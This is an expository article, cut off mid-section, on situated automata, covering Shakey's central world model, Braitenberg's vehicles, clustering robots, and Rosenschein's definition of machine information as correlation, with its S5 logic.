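# Situated automata: simple mechanisms, complex environments and the representations that observers attribute

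## Background: robots, internal models and three points of view

A situated automaton is a finite-state machine, such as a robot's control circuit, analysed together with the environment in which it operates. The term comes from Stanley Rosenschein, a computer scientist at SRI International in California. In the mid-1980s he set out to define what a machine's states convey about its surroundings without assuming that the machine stores sentences about them. In the same years Rodney Brooks, Philip Agre and David Chapman, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), were building robots and programs that coped with changing surroundings while storing little or no description of them. All four were reacting against a way of building robots that dated from the late 1960s.

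### The sense-model-plan-act design

In the older design, a robot's software runs through four stages. It reads the sensors, builds a description of the surroundings from those readings, searches for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal according to that description, and sends those actions to the motors. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) called this the sense-model-plan-act framework. Its decisive feature is that the planner works only from the description and has no contact with the world, so the plan is only as good as the description.

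The best-known example is Shakey, a wheeled robot that SRI developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey carried a television camera, an optical range-finder and touch sensors, and a radio link connected it to a large stationary computer. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, a collection of the project's technical reports, calls the model of the world the "heart" of the controlling software. This central model was a single data structure that all the other routines could read and change. In the second version of the system, completed in 1971, it consisted of statements about doors, wall faces, rooms, objects and the robot itself. These were written in predicate calculus, the standard logical language for properties of things and relations between them. A fragment that Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) reprint in *Shakey*, a retrospective on the project, includes `doorstatus(d1, open)`,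 `inroom(o1, r2)` and `at(robot, 6.2, 10)`. They mean that door d1 is open, object o1 is in room r2, and the robot is at the given coordinates, in feet.

A planning program called STRIPS used these statements, unchanged, as axioms. Given a task, STRIPS produced a plan, which was a sequence of preprogrammed actions such as going through a doorway or pushing a box (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972). It combined theorem proving with means-ends analysis, which looks for actions that reduce the difference between the present situation and the goal. Another program, PLANEX, then started the actions and monitored the results.

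### Slow computation and stale models

The stored model caused two problems. The first was the time it took to use. In a 1989 paper included in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990), Rosenschein wrote that deriving facts from a database of logical premises often takes too much computation for machines in continuous, high-speed interaction with their surroundings. Chapman (1989) gave a reason in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. A planner's database typically records what every block stands on, whether its top is clear and what label it bears, so it distinguishes an enormous number of situations, most of them irrelevant to the task. In his example, 45 labelled blocks allow 45! configurations, or about 10^56. He wrote that planners spend most of their time constructing models of possible worlds and working out their properties.

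Brooks attributed most of the delay to perception and model-building. He looked back at Shakey and two other early robots, the CART at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse, and found that all three were extremely slow but that planning and acting took relatively little of the computation. Slow inference was therefore only part of the problem, since filling the model took a lot of computation, as did reasoning from it when there were many objects. The computers of the day also contributed to the delay. Peter Hart, one of Shakey's builders, recalls in the retrospective by Kuipers and colleagues that the first machine had less main memory than the cache of an ordinary modern laptop. Faster hardware shortens the delay, but the number of configurations still explodes as objects are added.

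The other problem was that the model went out of date. Shakey's builders dealt carefully with changes that the robot itself made. A routine that moved the robot also updated the statement of its position. Other statements, such as one saying that the robot was next to a certain box, were stored with a list of the basic statements they depended on. When a program fetched such a statement, the system checked whether those basic statements were still in the model and deleted the dependent statement if any were missing. Nilsson's account shows how much work it took to keep the model consistent even in a world where nothing else moved.

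It gave no protection against changes from outside. Brooks reports that in some experiments a "gremlin" secretly moved a block, usually once in a run of many hours. Shakey's sensors did not register the move when it happened. At best, the software detected a discrepancy later, if the block mattered to the current subtask. The CART failed because shadows shifted as the sun moved, which upset the program that estimated the robot's position. Shakey avoided most such difficulties because its experimental area was half a dozen rooms with lighting that nearly eliminated shadows, containing large geometric blocks that the builders had painted so that the camera could pick out their edges. According to Brooks, the early work assumed, at least implicitly, that researchers could deal with a changing world after they had solved the static one, but nobody ever extended these robots in that way.

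Shakey checked the results of its actions as it carried out a plan. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, defined a reactive system as one that responds dynamically to changes in its environment, and excluded robots that follow a plan without verifying that its operations have the intended effects. Shakey's PLANEX software could detect that an action had gone wrong and replan from that point, and it could skip steps if the robot was closer to the goal than expected. The doorway routine also checked conditions as it ran. The software scanned a table of conditions and actions from the top until it found a condition that held, carried out the matching action, and then scanned again. The critics of the 1980s wanted this kind of responsiveness at the speed of animals and people, in surroundings that nobody had prepared, and they doubted that a system could achieve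 this while everything passed through a central model.

### Finite-state machines and their environments

The alternative needs a little vocabulary. A finite-state machine is a device with a finite number of possible internal states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Internal state means whatever the machine keeps from one moment to the next, such as the value of a register. At each tick of a clock the machine takes an input, and the rule, known as the next-state function, determines the new state from that input and the old state:

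s(t + 1) = f(i(t), s(t))

Here i(t) is the input at time t, s(t) is the state, and f is the next-state function. The function and a starting state s(0) determine what the machine does for any sequence of inputs.

Wooldridge (1994), in the survey page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, quotes an example of Kaelbling's about rain and wet ground that we can turn into a small machine. The machine has two input bits, one that is on when it rains and one that is on when the sun shines, and a register that holds 0 or 1. Rain sets the register to 1, sun without rain sets it to 0, and with neither, the register keeps its value. The register controls a robotic lawnmower, which stays in its shed while the value is 1.

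The environment is everything outside the machine that affects its inputs or that its outputs affect, including the weather, the shed and the lawn. Machine and environment are coupled when the influence runs both ways. The weather changes the register, the register determines whether the mower goes out, and going out changes both the grass and what the mower's sensors pick up. The circuit alone is therefore not enough to predict what the mower will do on a given afternoon. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) defines a system's global state as the state of the environment together with the local state of each component. The same local state can occur in many global states. For example, the register holds 1 in both a light drizzle and a thunderstorm.

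### Designer, machine and observer

There are three ways to describe what the mower's register does. The designer's specification is a statement of how the machine and its environment should relate: "when the register holds 1, the ground is wet". A description of the machine itself covers the register, some wiring and a voltage, without mentioning ground or water. An observer who sees the mower stay indoors after a shower says that it remembers the rain, or that it is waiting for the grass to dry.

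*The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling* (Clancey, 1989) made this separation the basis for comparing the robots of the 1980s. William Clancey, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Institute for Research on Learning in Palo Alto, proposed asking of any robot whether the representations belong to the robot, its designer or an observer. He thought that much of cognitive science had mistaken observers' descriptions of behaviour for the mechanisms that cause it. An observer who says the mower "remembers the rain" summarises its behaviour fairly, but can easily make this mistake by supposing that the machine must contain a record with "rain" in it. Someone who opens the case and finds one bit and no record can make the opposite mistake, concluding that the machine holds no information about the weather even though the bit changes systematically with the weather.

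With Shakey the question hardly came up. An experimenter at a teletype entered a statement into the model with the command ASSERT and could list the matching statements with FETCH. The formula `inroom(o1, r2)` was the designer's notation, the content of the machine's memory and what an observer got back on asking which objects were in room r2, so the three descriptions used the same words. The descriptions differ when the designer works with formulas but puts only a circuit into the robot. Fagin and colleagues describe the kind of knowledge that one can still ascribe to such a circuit as external. A designer uses this knowledge to reason about the system, but the component itself cannot answer questions based on it, and the mower has no equivalent of FETCH.

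### The researchers and the name

Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, compared two conceptions of machine knowledge. In the usual one, which he called the interpreted-symbolic-structure approach, a machine knows a fact if its state encodes a sentence expressing that fact, or if such a sentence follows from others that it encodes. He contrasted this with the situated-automata approach, which analyses knowledge as a relation between the state of the machine and the state of its environment over time, but still uses logic as the language of the analysis. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Provable Epistemic Properties*, applied the idea to digital hardware from the level of gates and delays upwards, and introduced Rex, a language for constructing machines whose informational properties a designer can prove. Leslie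 Kaelbling and Rosenschein later continued the work at Teleos Research, a company in Palo Alto.

Researchers at MIT started from dissatisfaction with plans and central models more than with theories of knowledge. In 1986 Brooks published the subsumption architecture, a way of building a robot's control system in layers, and he developed the general case for it in papers up to 1991. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays a video game by deciding from moment to moment what to do. Chapman later recalled that in 1985 several researchers, including him, had independently concluded that activity does not need plans.

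Brooks's survey credits Agre and Chapman with the insight that most daily activity is routine, and that an agent's representations of objects can be based on its interactions with them. It credits Rosenschein and Kaelbling with showing that an observer can legitimately speak of an agent's beliefs and goals even if the agent manipulates no symbolic data structures as it runs. The lesson Brooks draws from his own group's work is that one must build complete robots and test them in a changing world. He describes the machinery of all three groups in the same way, as combinatorial circuits plus a little timing circuitry. If he is right, the groups disagreed about how to design such circuits and, above all, about how to describe them.

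No common name for the work took hold. Brooks mentions "reactive planning", which he considered an oxymoron, and "behavior-based" robots. Chapman objected to calling Pengi reactive, because its visual system keeps some internal state and the program can therefore respond differently to identical sensor readings. Strictly, "situated automata" refers to Rosenschein's theory, and Fagin and colleagues use the term this way. Clancey uses it more loosely for the whole group, including Brooks's robots, Agre's programs and the imaginary vehicles that Valentino Braitenberg described in a 1984 book.

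The loose sense is convenient, but it hides a difference that Clancey himself noticed. Rosenschein formally specified which conditions in the world his machines' states should match, and which permanent facts about the machine and its environment he was assuming. Brooks built circuits without specifying either. A proof about one of Rosenschein's machines therefore does not apply to one of Brooks's robots until someone supplies the missing assumptions.

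### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of this work tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that complex behaviour does not require a complex mechanism. Agre and Chapman speak of the interaction of "very simple machinery" with its environment, and Clancey writes that simple mechanisms can produce what observers would call search, tracking or avoidance. This claim is about causes, and one can test it by building a small machine and seeing what it does. The result may not generalise, since a task that looks hard may have an easy solution in one setting but not in another.

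The claim that a machine can carry information without symbols is about meaning. It rests on a definition of information as correlation between states of the machine and states of the world, and on proofs that particular circuits satisfy that definition. It does not imply that the machine is simple, and a machine without symbols could still be very large. Rosenschein and Kaelbling concede in their 1990 report that a circuit that responds in constant time may, in the worst case, need an exponential number of gates.

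The boldest claim, chiefly associated with Brooks, is that robots, or even most of intelligence, can do without representation altogether. Brooks is more cautious in *Intelligence Without Reason*, where he says that *complete* internal models of the external world are impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action, which leaves room for partial ones. Small mechanisms that behave well do not establish the bolder claim, because they may have states that carry information, as the mower's register does. Whether that register counts against Brooks depends on whether a bit that goes on and off with the weather already represents the weather, and watching the mower cannot settle that question.

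## How simple mechanisms produce behaviour that looks planned

The claim about causes is the easiest of the three to test. The test requires cases where someone can list the whole mechanism, and where an observer who hadn't seen the list would have guessed something more elaborate. Several such cases exist, some imaginary and some built.

### An ant on a beach

The best-known illustration predates the robots of the 1980s. It comes from "The Psychology of Thinking", a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. An ant walks home across a beach shaped by wind and waves. It climbs a steep slope at an angle, goes round a pebble, and leaves an irregular, angular track. Simon imagines showing an unlabelled sketch of the track to a friend, who might take it for the path of an expert skier, a boat beating upwind between shoals, or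 a student searching for a proof in geometry. The ant's abilities are much more modest than these guesses imply. It has a general sense of where home lies and deals with each obstacle on reaching it, because it cannot see far enough to plan its route.

Simon's hypothesis is that an ant's behaviour on a beach looks complex over time largely because the beach is complex. Suppose that the ant heads for home, crosses steep slopes at an angle and goes round whatever it cannot climb. If there are two hundred obstacles in the way, its track will have about two hundred detours. On a bare floor, the same rules would produce a straight line. Simon regarded the hypothesis as empirical, to be tested by attributing a few simple properties to the ant and checking whether they account for what it does on this beach and similar ones. He also suggested designing an automaton about the size of the ant, with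 comparable legs and senses and a few such rules, and asking how much its behaviour would differ from the ant's.

The beach explains the bends in the track but not why the track ends at the nest. Simon attributes that to the ant's sense of direction, which he takes for granted. The hypothesis has a similar gap when he extends it to human beings. He replaces "ant" with "man", restricts the claim to thinking, and proposes counting a person's stored memories as part of the environment to which the person adapts. This makes the claim weaker than it sounds. Someone who believes that people think with elaborate internal models could accept it, since the models would be in the memory that Simon counts as environment.

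### Braitenberg's vehicles

Valentino Braitenberg's vehicles lack even a sense of direction. He presented them as thought experiments in his 1984 book *Vehicles*, though Cosma Shalizi points out in a review that all of them could be built and that engineers had made very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s. One of the simplest has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each wheel with its own motor. A wire connects each sensor to one motor, and the more light the sensor receives, the faster that motor turns its wheel.

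What the vehicle does depends on which sensor drives which wheel. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right sensor 0.5, and suppose a reading of 1 drives a wheel at 10 centimetres per second. If the wires cross, the right wheel runs at 8 cm/s and the left at 5 cm/s. The vehicle then swings to the left, towards the lamp. With the wheels 10 cm apart, its rate of turn is

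ω = (v_right − v_left) / b = (8 − 5) / 10 = 0.3 radians per second,

or about 17 degrees per second, while the point midway between the wheels moves forward at 6.5 cm/s. As the vehicle comes round, the two readings draw level and the turning stops. If it swings too far, the right sensor receives more light, the left wheel speeds up, and the vehicle comes back into line. Both readings also rise as the lamp gets nearer, so the vehicle accelerates until it hits the lamp.

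If the wires run straight back instead, the left wheel gets 8 cm/s and the right 5 cm/s. The vehicle turns away from the lamp at the same 17 degrees per second, and slows down as the light on its sensors fades. The two vehicles differ only in where two wires end, but Braitenberg described them as an observer might. He called the crossed vehicle "aggressive", because it charges at lights as if it wanted to destroy them, and the uncrossed one a "coward", because it is restless near a light and calm once it has got away.

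Braitenberg then made the light slow the wheels instead of speeding them up. If each wheel runs at 1 minus the reading of its sensor, the same lamp gives four cases (wheel speeds again as fractions of 10 cm/s):

| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turns | Near the lamp | In the dark | Braitenberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrossed, light speeds the wheel | 0.8 | 0.5 | away | speeds up | stops | coward |
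| Crossed, light speeds the wheel | 0.5 | 0.8 | towards | speeds up | stops | aggressive |
| Uncrossed, light slows the wheel | 0.2 | 0.5 | towards | slows and rests | full speed | loves the source |
| Crossed, light slows the wheel | 0.5 | 0.2 | away | slows, then leaves if drawn elsewhere | full speed | explorer |

Later vehicles have little extra machinery, but people describe them in grander terms. One has four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter, some of which speed up the wheels while others slow them. Braitenberg says one cannot help admitting that it has values and even knowledge. In another, a stronger stimulus drives the wheel faster up to a certain point and slower beyond it. This vehicle may approach a lamp, turn away when the light becomes too strong, circle back and start again. Braitenberg warns that the variety of its behaviour is hard to imagine,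 so even someone who knows the wiring completely may have to run the vehicle to find out what it will do.

The neurophysiologist Grey Walter had built machines with a response of this sort in Bristol in the late 1940s. Simon mentions one, a "turtle" that explored a surface and periodically sought its nest to recharge its batteries. The machines, usually called tortoises, had a photocell, a touch contact and a circuit with two valve amplifiers. A tortoise steered towards moderate light and away from bright light, and a lamp shone in the hutch where the charger was. With a full battery, the tortoise approached the hutch, found the lamp too bright at the entrance and wandered off again. As the battery ran down, the amplifier behind the photocell lost sensitivity, so the same lamp produced only a moderate signal and the tortoise went in. Its return depended on the weak battery and on where Walter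 had put the lamp. The circuit contained no record of where the hutch was, although an observer would say that the tortoise went home when it was hungry.

### Robots that heap up blocks

The surroundings in those examples stay much the same, but Marinus Maris and René te Boekhorst (1996) studied robots that rearranged theirs. *Artificial Life*, a set of University of Zurich lecture notes by Pfeifer, Kunz and colleagues (2001), describes the experiment. Usually three to five robots, called Didabots, drove around an arena of randomly scattered cubes. Each robot had infrared sensors at the front left and front right that responded to objects within about 5 cm. Its program had a single rule. If something stimulated a sensor on one side, the robot turned a little toward the other side, and otherwise it drove forward.

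Over time the cubes gathered into clusters. The run that Pfeifer and colleagues illustrate ended with two clusters and some cubes by the walls. Maris and te Boekhorst repeated the experiment many times and always got a few clusters and a few cubes at the edge. In an arena with these proportions, one could predict with high certainty that there would be only a few clusters, but not where they would form.

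The heaps form because each Didabot has a blind spot directly ahead. When it meets a cube head on, the cube fits between its two sensors and neither responds, so the robot keeps driving and pushes the cube along. It stops pushing when the cube slips off to one side or when a second cube comes within range of either sensor. In the second case, the robot turns away and leaves the two cubes together. A pair is a larger obstacle than a single cube, so another robot is more likely to leave a third cube there. This is a form of what biologists call stigmergy, in which agents coordinate by responding to changes that others have made in the environment, without exchanging messages.

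The heaps therefore form mainly because of where the sensors are placed and how large the cubes are. Gauci, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Clustering Objects with Robots That Do Not Compute*, note that the objects in this experiment could be no larger than the distance between the two sensors. A wider cube would stimulate at least one sensor, and the robot would turn away. Adding a third sensor in the middle, with a rule to turn away from whatever it detected, should make the robot turn away from cubes of any size. This is a prediction from the mechanism rather than an experimental result, but it shows that the program explains little of the behaviour. Maris and te Boekhorst describe the process in their subtitle as heap formation through "behavioral error".

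The same account fits the cubes along the walls. A robot that pushes a cube to the wall eventually detects the wall beside the cube, turns, and leaves the cube behind. Song, Kim and Shell observe in *Self-Organized Clustering of Square Objects by Multiple Robots* that a flat wall has much the same geometry as a very large cluster. According to their survey, Maris and te Boekhorst counted cubes at the wall as "lost". A robot trying to tidy the arena would have a reason to fetch these cubes, but the Didabots drive past them.

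Georgia Tech's *Simple Robots, Smart Algorithms* describes how a team led by Dana Randall and Daniel Goldman removed all sensors, communication, memory and computation from a group of robots. The team exploited the robots' physical characteristics so that the group could still accomplish a set of tasks.

### How readily people attribute purposes

In their lecture notes, Pfeifer and colleagues ask readers what the Didabots are doing. Typical answers, they write, are that the robots are cleaning up, making free space, or trying to build clusters of cubes. They accept these answers as descriptions of behaviour from an observer's standpoint, but note that the word "trying" adds an intention. They do not report how many people gave each answer.

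Psychologists had measured the tendency much earlier. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed a short animated film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened and closed like a door. They asked one group of 34 students to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, in most cases people, who chased, fought or hid from one another. The remaining student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms.

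This is strong evidence that people will talk about purposes even when they see no face, body or speech. It bears less directly on robots, because Heider and Simmel arranged the movements by hand. The chase was therefore planned, though by the film-makers and not by the triangle. Nobody choreographed the Didabots' individual movements, and the heaps resulted from the robots' encounters with the cubes. An observer could see a purpose equally quickly in both cases, but inferring a plan behind the movements would be a mistake only with the robots.

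Drawings can mislead in the same way. Clancey discusses AARON, a program by the artist Harold Cohen that drew people standing in a garden. Viewers see depth in the pictures, with one figure behind another. The program produced this effect by following two-dimensional constraints, such as finding enough space on the page, and it kept no photograph-like internal image of the drawing as it worked. It did have a general, sparse representation of objects, but an observer is likely to be wrong about which internal descriptions it used.

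### Uphill analysis and downhill invention

Braitenberg's vehicles led him to a general rule, which he called the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's introduction to a simulator of the machines, the law means that guessing an internal structure from behaviour alone is much harder than creating a structure that produces the behaviour. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) also quotes his remark that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity.

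A deterministic mechanism with a given starting state and surroundings can behave in only one way, so one can find out what it does by letting it run. Inferring the mechanism from the behaviour is harder because many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. An observer who sees a machine head for a lamp therefore cannot conclude from this alone that it contains a plan for reaching the lamp, or any other particular mechanism.

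The gathering of objects provides a real example. At least four kinds of robot have done it, by different means:

- The Didabots push cubes that fit between their sensors.
- Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg, in *From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, report that a group of robots gathered 81 scattered objects into one pile. These robots had grippers, with a switch that responded when a robot was pushing more than a certain number of objects.
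- Song and colleagues used robots with bumpers that drove straight and made a random turn when the bumper was pressed. A single box was too light to press it, but two or more boxes together were heavy enough. In three trials of 90 minutes, with five robots and 20 boxes, clusters formed each time, most of them against the walls.
- Gauci and colleagues gave each robot one forward-looking sensor, which could tell whether it pointed at an object, at another robot or at neither, but not how far away anything was. The robots had no memory. Six numbers, a left and a right wheel speed for each of the three readings, made up the entire controller.

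An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the best, found those six numbers by rewarding controllers that brought objects together quickly. In ten trials with five physical robots and 20 objects, an average of 86.5% of the objects were in one cluster after ten minutes. In simulation, the robots moved to the outside of the group of objects and circled it, nudging the objects inwards. An observer who says that these robots are gathering objects is at least describing what the designers selected for. Nothing in the Didabots' rule corresponds to that description, though an observer could not tell this from the heaps alone.

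The rule also counts against hasty explanations in terms of simple mechanisms. Pfeifer and colleagues add that behaviour which looks simple need not come from a simple mechanism, and their own examples from biology need similar caution. Ants sort their brood into piles, and Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues proposed a model in which an ant decides by chance, according to what lies nearby. If f is the estimated fraction of nearby places that hold objects of the same type, the probabilities of picking an object up and of putting it down are

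P(pick up) = (k₁ / (k₁ + f))² and P(put down) = (f / (k₂ + f))²,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants. With k₁ = 0.1, for instance, an ant always picks up an isolated object (f = 0), but it picks up an object in a half-full neighbourhood (f = 0.5) less than 3% of the time. Objects leave sparse places and accumulate in dense ones, and the simulated piles develop much as real ones do. This establishes that the rule is sufficient to produce piles. Whether ants follow it is a further question, because another rule might produce the same piles, as it does with the robots.

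In Charlotte Hemelrijk's simulations of social animals, artificial creatures helped one another in a pattern that looked like tit for tat, the strategy of returning only as much help as one has received, although none of them kept track of help given or received. The result removes a reason for assuming that apes must keep track, but it is not evidence that they do not.

### Telling mechanisms apart by experiment

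Much of this uncertainty comes from recording too little or watching without intervening. An observer who records only the final heaps cannot distinguish the Didabots from Gauci's robots, but one who tracks their paths will see that only Gauci's robots circle the objects. Intervening can distinguish mechanisms more clearly, because the observer can put the machine in situations where the candidate mechanisms should produce different behaviour.

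If a lamp is directly in front of Braitenberg's "coward" or "aggressive" vehicle, the vehicle's two sensors read the same, so it drives straight ahead and may hit the lamp. If the lamp is moved to the left, the coward turns away from it and the aggressive vehicle turns towards it.

The "aggressive" and "loving" vehicles are harder to tell apart this way. With the lamp on the left as before, the right wheel runs 3 cm/s faster than the left in both machines, so both turn towards the lamp at 17 degrees per second. With the left sensor covered, the "aggressive" vehicle has wheel speeds of 5 cm/s on the left and 0 on the right, and the "loving" one has 10 and 5. Both turn right at the same rate, so an observer who records only turning still cannot distinguish them, although their forward speeds differ, at 2.5 and 7.5 cm/s. The clearest test is to cover both sensors, which stops the first vehicle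 and makes the second drive at full speed. A useful intervention produces different behaviour from each candidate mechanism, so the experimenter has to think of the candidates before choosing it.

The same method can detect reliance on a stored position. Suppose a third vehicle stores the lamp's position and steers by it until it next senses the lamp. If someone moves the lamp in between, this vehicle continues towards the old place, while the two wired vehicles respond immediately. The "gremlin" that moved Shakey's blocks carried out this experiment and showed that the robot was working from a record. For robots that gather objects, the equivalent test would be to change the objects. The Didabots should fail to gather cubes wider than the gap between their sensors, whereas Gauci and colleagues say that their method sets no theoretical limit on size. Song's robots should treat a box with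 a brick inside it like a group of boxes.

Experiments of this kind are limited because they change only what reaches the sensors and record only what the wheels do. Imagine two vehicles that behave like the "aggressive" one, the first with crossed wires and the second with a chip. The chip reads both sensors, calculates the direction of the lamp and stores it in a register, then uses the register and the total brightness to calculate the same wheel speeds that the wires would have given. If the chip is fast enough, moving the lamp and covering the sensors will produce the same movements in both vehicles. An experimenter has to open the case to tell them apart. Holding the register at a false value while the lamp stays where it is will make the second vehicle steer in the wrong direction, while the first has no such register to change.

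## What a machine state says: information defined as correlation

Calling a register's value false assumes that the value is about something, and inspecting the hardware does not show what that is. The chip in the second vehicle holds a pattern of bits that might go with a low battery in another machine. Rosenschein set out to replace the view that ties knowledge to stored sentences, under which a register holds no knowledge until somebody supplies a code for reading its bits as sentences. He instead defined a register's information content as what must be true of the world whenever the register holds its current value.

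### Worlds, times and locations

Rosenschein gave the definition most compactly in the 1989 paper that he and Kaelbling included in their report. A location, in his sense, is anything that can have different values at different times, such as a register, a wire or the position of a robot. A world is one complete history, a function w that gives the value w(a, t) of every location a at every time t. W is the set of possible worlds, which excludes any history that breaks a law of nature or conflicts with how the machine is built.

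A proposition is a set of pairs (w, t), the moments in possible histories at which it is true. "The robot is at cell 2" is the set of all moments at which the robot is at cell 2. One proposition implies another if every moment in the first set also belongs to the second.

The meaning function M_a takes each value v of location a to a proposition:

M_a(v) = {(w, t) : w is in W and w(a, t) = v}

Location a then carries the information that p, written K(a, p), under this condition:

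K(a, p) is true at (w, t) if and only if M_a(v) implies p, where v = w(a, t).

Kaelbling and Rosenschein put the same condition in words in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*. A variable carries the information that p if p is true in every world state where the variable has the value it has now.

M_a(v) is the set of moments at which a has the value v. It is informative only because W excludes impossible histories. If W excludes every history in which the register holds 2 while the robot is somewhere other than cell 2, then the moments at which the register holds 2 are a subset of the moments at which the robot is at cell 2, so the register's holding 2 implies that the robot is at cell 2.

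### A robot on a ring

A robot moves around a ring of four cells, numbered 0 to 3 clockwise, stepping one cell clockwise at every tick. Its only sensor reads 1 at cell 0 and 0 everywhere else. A two-bit register counts the steps, going from 3 back to 0, except that after each reading of 1 the circuit sets the register to 1. The robot starts at cell 0 with 0 in the register.

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
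|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Sensor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Register | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If the wheels never slip, this is the only possible history. The register holds 2 at ticks 2, 6, 10 and so on, exactly when the robot is at cell 2. The value 2 therefore carries the information that the robot is at cell 2.

If the wheels slip on a tick, the robot stays where it is but the register still advances. After one slip at cell 1, the register holds 2 while the robot is still at cell 1, then 3 at cell 2, and 0 at cell 3. When the robot next reaches cell 0, the sensor reading of 1 corrects the register by setting it to 1 as the robot steps to cell 1. How much information a register value carries about the robot's position depends on how many slips are possible in a lap, which runs from one arrival at cell 0 to the next.

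| Register | Cell, if the wheels never slip | Cell, with at most one slip per lap | Cell, with any number of slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 or 0 | any |
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | any |
| 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 | any |
| 3 | 3 | 2 or 3 | any |

The circuit is the same in all three columns, and it behaves the same on any lap in which the wheels don't slip. If the wheels can slip without limit, the value 2 carries no information about where the robot is, even when the robot is at cell 2. The value does still convey that the robot was not at cell 0 one tick earlier, since a reading of 1 would have set the register to 1.

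### Background constraints

"The wheels never slip" is a background constraint, a permanent fact about the machine and its environment that the designer assumes and on which information content depends. The ring robot's other constraints include that the ring has four cells, the sensor works, and the robot started at cell 0. If someone swaps the motor wires so that the robot goes anticlockwise, the register behaves exactly as before, but its value 1 now correlates with cell 3. An engineer who had only a complete diagram of the register's circuit could not say which cell any value stands for.

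The direction of travel is a fact about the robot's own actions. Kaelbling and Rosenschein point out that the information in an internal state depends on constraints on the rest of the system, including the part that chooses actions. Tighter constraints let the designer deduce more from a given value. This complicates the designer's work, because a later change to the steering can alter the information in a register that nobody has modified.

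David Israel, a colleague of Rosenschein's at SRI, found the same dependence outside machines in an essay in Moore and Israel (1986), *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age. In his example, a hydrangea's being red carries the information that the soil in which it first grew was rich in iron. (The colour actually depends on acidity and aluminium, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Such regularities hold only under normal conditions. Unsupported bodies, for example, fall towards the Earth, but not inside a spaceship. Israel adds that content also varies with circumstances. Two red hydrangeas side by side are in the same state but carry information about different patches of soil. Likewise, two ring robots with 2 in their registers carry information about different rings, and neither needs a name for its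 ring.

Israel concluded that what a state conveys is a fact about the state, its circumstances and the regularities in force, rather than a matter of whim or a fact about the state alone. That seems right for the ring robot. Once someone has fixed the constraints, the entries in the table follow by calculation and don't depend on any observer's opinion.

### Information without formulas

The register holds two bits, and nothing in it resembles the formula `at(robot, 2)`. Any other assignment of bit patterns to the four counts would carry the same information if the circuit used it consistently. Rosenschein's general point is that any value systematically correlated with p can carry the information that p. The value that does so can differ between locations, and the same value can mean different things at different locations.

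A single value also carries many pieces of information at once. If the wheels never slip, the value 2 carries the information that the robot is at cell 2, that it is at an even-numbered cell, that it is not at cell 0, that the sensor now reads 0, and that it will read 1 in two ticks. Infinitely many formulas follow from the same two bits. No machine could store them all separately, and the register stores none of them. Rosenschein concludes that the speed at which a machine can keep a value up to date does not depend on how hard it is to prove theorems in the language the designer uses to describe what the value conveys. The ring circuit only adds 1 or resets, however complex that description is.

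A circuit can also lose information. Suppose a wire is on when the register holds 2 or 3. If there is no slipping, the wire being on carries only the information that the robot is at cell 2 or cell 3, because both counts produce the same signal. Kaelbling and Rosenschein describe mapping several values to one as a form of forgetting.

### Why the logic is S5

Carrying information, as defined here, obeys the modal logic S5. The values of location a sort all possible moments into blocks, one for each value, so every moment belongs to exactly one block. K(a, p) is true at a moment if p is true throughout that moment's block. Fagin and colleagues list five axioms for S5, and each follows from this division into blocks.

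| Axiom | In words | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| All tautologies | Ordinary propositional logic applies. | Propositions are sets, and "and", "or" and "not" are operations on them. |
| K(a, p) and K(a, p → q) imply K(a, q) | Whatever follows from carried information is also carried. | If p and "if p then q" are true throughout the block, so is q. |
| K(a, p) implies p | Only truths are carried. | The present moment belongs to its own block. |
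| K(a, p) implies K(a, K(a, p)) | If a carries p, it carries the information that it does. | Every moment in the block has the same block, so K(a, p) is true at all of them or none. |
| not K(a, p) implies K(a, not K(a, p)) | If a does not carry p, it carries the information that it does not. | As above. |

There are also two rules of inference. Modus ponens derives q from p and "if p then q". The other rule derives K(a, p) from a proof of p, since a proposition that is true at every moment is true throughout every block.

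The last axiom is the strangest as a claim about people, who are often unaware of what they don't know, but it is unproblematic for the register. With at most one slip per lap, the robot could be at cell 1 or cell 2 whenever the register holds 2, so the register does not carry the information that the robot is at cell 2. The statement "The register does not settle whether the robot is at cell 2" is therefore true whenever the register holds 2, so by definition the register carries that information too, without a second register to monitor it.

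Moore and Israel wanted a logic of human-like belief, so they proposed a weaker principle, that someone who believes P does not also believe that they don't believe it. This rules out false introspection without assuming perfect introspection. The word "knows" can mislead here because both groups at SRI used similar operators for different purposes. Moore and Israel's axioms idealise a reasoner, while Rosenschein's follow from sorting moments by the value of a register.

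### Combining the parts of a machine

A real machine has too many states for anyone to list, so the designer needs to work out what the whole conveys from what its parts convey. If [a, b] is the compound location made up of a and b, then

M_[a,b]([u, v]) = M_a(u) ∩ M_b(v).

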